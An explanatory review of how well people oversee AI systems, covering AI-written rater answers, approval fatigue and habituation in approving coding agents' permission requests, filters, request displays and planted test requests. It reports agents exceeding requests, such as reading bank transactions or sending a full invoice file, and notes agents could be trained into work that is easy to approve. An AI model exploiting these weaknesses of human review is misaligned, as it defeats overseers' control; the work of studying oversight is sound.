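Reviewers have no dependable way to catch AI-written answers. The researchers who had noticed them mostly went by writing style or unusually fast completion. Judging style is subjective, and a worker who writes formally may lose their pay for it. Velutharambath and colleagues also point out that warning workers about AI may prompt some of them to use it.

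Disabling copy and paste would also rule out the kind of rationale that worked best in 2016. Raters could highlight a passage on the page instead, which would still show where they claim to have looked. An AI could tell them what to highlight, but they would at least have to find it.

The damage depends on how much the rater hands over to a chatbot. If the rater chooses honestly and uses a chatbot only to write the reason, the choice is still a person's, though the written reason may not be why they made it. If the chatbot also makes the choice, the developer is paying for an AI's preferences while believing they are human. The developer might detect this by comparing the rater's choices with those of common chatbots, but a careful rater would often agree with the chatbots too. The comparison would be most informative on pairs where the developer knows that chatbots tend to pick the wrong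 response.

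## Repeated approval of AI agents' actions

Someone supervising an AI agent, a system that can run commands, change files or send messages, often has no real decision to make when it asks for approval, unlike a rater comparing two chatbot answers. A coding agent may stop to ask whether it can install a package, run a test or delete a temporary folder, and nearly all of these requests are harmless. The person clicks "approve", and the agent continues until its next request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers can face dozens or hundreds of these requests a day, often in the middle of other work.

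### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. These rates don't prove that users approve requests without checking them, because if one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which is better evidence of how carefully they review. This may mean they read plans more closely, but people can also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

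Many users stop reviewing individual requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic plausibly interprets this as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent but step in only when necessary. However, the interruptions don't show that users were catching harmful actions, since the most common reason for interrupting was to supply technical context or corrections, and another was that the agent was slow.

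OpenAI has seen similar behaviour with its own coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that 720 of 10,000 sampled actions inside the company would have needed a person's approval. They also found that a sizable minority of users had given Codex permission to run any command beginning with "python" without asking, a permission that covers almost anything a program can do.

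*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. The study covers only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how often approval fails.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

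Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" in two ways. The first is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The second is loss of skill, because people who leave a task to an agent get less practice at it and become worse at judging the result.

Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for approval fatigue among people supervising agents consists mainly of developers' accounts of their own boredom and statements by AI companies. Their evidence for loss of skill comes from studies of people who used AI for their own work, including one that found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, which is a different task from supervising an agent.

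Applying these studies to agents relies on an analogy with older machines. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. The analogy is reasonable, but the paper cites no study that followed people supervising agents over months and measured whether they caught fewer errors. The researchers also warn of a possible feedback loop, in which developers train agents on the approvals of tired users and so produce agents whose work is easy to approve.

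They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts as soon as the user approves.

### Getting used to the question

Habituation means responding less to something as it recurs without consequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 field experiment in which people accepted consent dialogs with little thought when the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate.

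In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct test using permission requests. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but weren't told which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

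The fall from 17% to 5% is what habituation would produce. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. Testers who clicked through requests quickly may also have reached their fiftieth sooner, which would exaggerate the decline. Most testers missed the command even when they had seen few requests, which is just as important as the decline. They worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so developers protecting their own projects might do better. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing these requests with an automated check.

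### Missing what is rare

Another problem would remain even if every request looked different. People miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites their work and other studies as showing that untrained people can miss at least 40% of targets when 10% or fewer of the images contain one. Many real targets are much rarer. Breast screening in North America, for example, finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

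*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that there is no target. They also raise fewer false alarms, so part of the effect is that they are more reluctant to report a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches in which targets appeared 10% and 50% of the time, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

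Making people search for longer has mostly failed to help. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), the low-prevalence effect persisted when people were forced to wait before answering, and when an eye tracker showed them which areas they had not yet looked at. Waiting was also one of the forcing designs in the meal-planning experiment, but a quarter of the AI's suggestions there were wrong, and waiting may do less for a reviewer who expects to find nothing wrong.

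These experiments mostly used pictures, whereas a person reviewing an agent's actions can see a dangerous command and not understand it. The miss rates are therefore only a rough guide to how often people miss dangerous actions by agents.

### Two hundred requests a day

Suppose a developer gets 200 requests a day, and one in 1,000 is harmful. The developer would then see an average of one harmful request every five working days, or 50 among the 50,000 requests over 250 working days.

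| Share of harmful requests missed | Missed in a year | Caught in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, as in some searches for rare targets | 20 | 30 |
| 86%, as among all of Anthropic's testers | 43 | 7 |
| 95%, as among testers after 50 or more requests | 47 or 48 | 2 or 3 |

At ten seconds per request, the developer would spend about 139 hours a year checking requests. That might still be worthwhile if one of the harmful requests would delete a company's database, but the cost-benefit inequality from the maze studies suggests that few people would keep checking for such a rare reward.

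Most required steps would be impractical at this rate, since a 30-second answer for each of the 200 requests would take 100 minutes a day. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?", but only at high-stakes moments.

### Asking less often

The obvious remedy is to ask people only about requests that need their judgement. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, 2026) tested two ways of doing this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. In one, it tried to read the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

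| How the assistant asked | Average number of requests | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Before every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Only when an AI check flagged the action | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| According to rules the participant had set | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The AI check passed all seven unrequested actions on to the participants, so the second group faced the same seven decisions with fewer harmless requests in between, yet did no better than the first group. But the session took about 11 minutes, which gave participants little time to get tired, and unrequested actions were not rare, since they made up more than a third of the total. The experiment therefore could not show whether fewer requests help someone who has already approved 150 requests that day.

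In the third group, participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Even counting the actions that their "never" rules blocked automatically, they stopped fewer unrequested actions than people who were asked to approve each action. Yan added some people to this group without random assignment, which weakens the comparison. Some of the unrequested actions were also fairly harmless, and participants may have wanted them. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

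How much a filter helps depends on how many of the remaining harmful requests the reviewer catches. Suppose a filter in the invented example sends the developer 90% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, and approves the rest automatically. The developer now sees about two requests a day, and about one in 12 is harmful. If the developer catches 60% of the harmful requests they see, the filter and developer together stop 54% of all harmful requests. If the developer still catches only 14%, the total is about 12%, slightly lower than with no filter, because the developer never sees the harmful requests that the filter approves.

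Software can also block requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Of the 116 it let through, the human testers had refused six. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, a very small gain for the work of reviewing every request. Anthropic made the check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from August 2026. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

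### Showing what the request would do

A person who pays attention may still lack the information to decide. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval requests in current products show only a raw command on a single line.

Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv". The recipient and file name look fine, but the file contains every row of the invoices. Reviewers can't see this from the request. They need the user's original instruction and a record of how the agent made the file, preferably one that doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

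The researchers tested four displays with 80 volunteers, 20 for each display. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
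| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Organising those facts around their combined effect may have helped further, but the improvement over showing the full log could be due to chance.

If only one request in 1,000 were unsafe, moving from the short description to the best display would catch about 0.3 more unsafe requests per 1,000 and refuse about 58 more safe ones. That is roughly 190 more safe requests refused for each additional unsafe one caught. Reviewers who rarely saw an unsafe request would probably refuse less often, but they might also miss more unsafe ones. Reading the best display 200 times a day would take about 110 minutes, so it makes more sense for a small number of selected requests.

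### Planting harmful requests as a test

An organisation can plant harmful requests to test whether its reviewers catch them, since approval rates can't show this. Airports test baggage screeners this way with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag. Screeners get feedback on these images, and at many airports those who miss too many must retrain and pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

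At one European airport, screeners caught 88% of the planted threats. They might do worse with real ones, because some planted images look fake and screeners can learn to spot these without getting better at finding weapons. When 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, they judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

Planted cases can also improve detection. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Students found more of the ordinary Ts when the researchers supplemented the 250 ordinary displays with 50 that had a planted T and feedback. They also found more when the researchers grouped similar extra displays in the middle. False alarms stayed rare, although *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* mentions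 an earlier experiment in which a similar method increased them.

Later experiments suggested that the planted cases worked by making targets seem more common, and that they mostly helped people notice targets like the planted ones. Someone who reviews many planted requests to delete files might therefore get better at noticing deletions, but not at noticing a confidential file being sent to the wrong person.

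Measuring detection takes far fewer planted cases than improving it. In the invented example, one planted request a day would give 20 results a month. If the developer caught 12 of them, the true detection rate would probably lie between 39% and 78%. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to distinguish a fairly careful reviewer from one who catches 14%. To match the proportion in Becker and colleagues' experiment, the developer would need 40 planted requests a day on top of the 200 real ones.

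Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors to test people who review agents' actions, and giving those who miss them a break, a change of task or retraining. Anthropic's experiment shows that such tests are feasible, since its software changed only the text on the screen and approving the planted command did nothing. But the experiment planted only one command per person, to measure detection, and did not test whether repeated planting would improve it. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that data on reviewers' behaviour can be used for workplace surveillance. If an employer judged reviewers by their detection rate, they could raise it by refusing anything unusual, so the employer would also need to count the harmless requests they refused.
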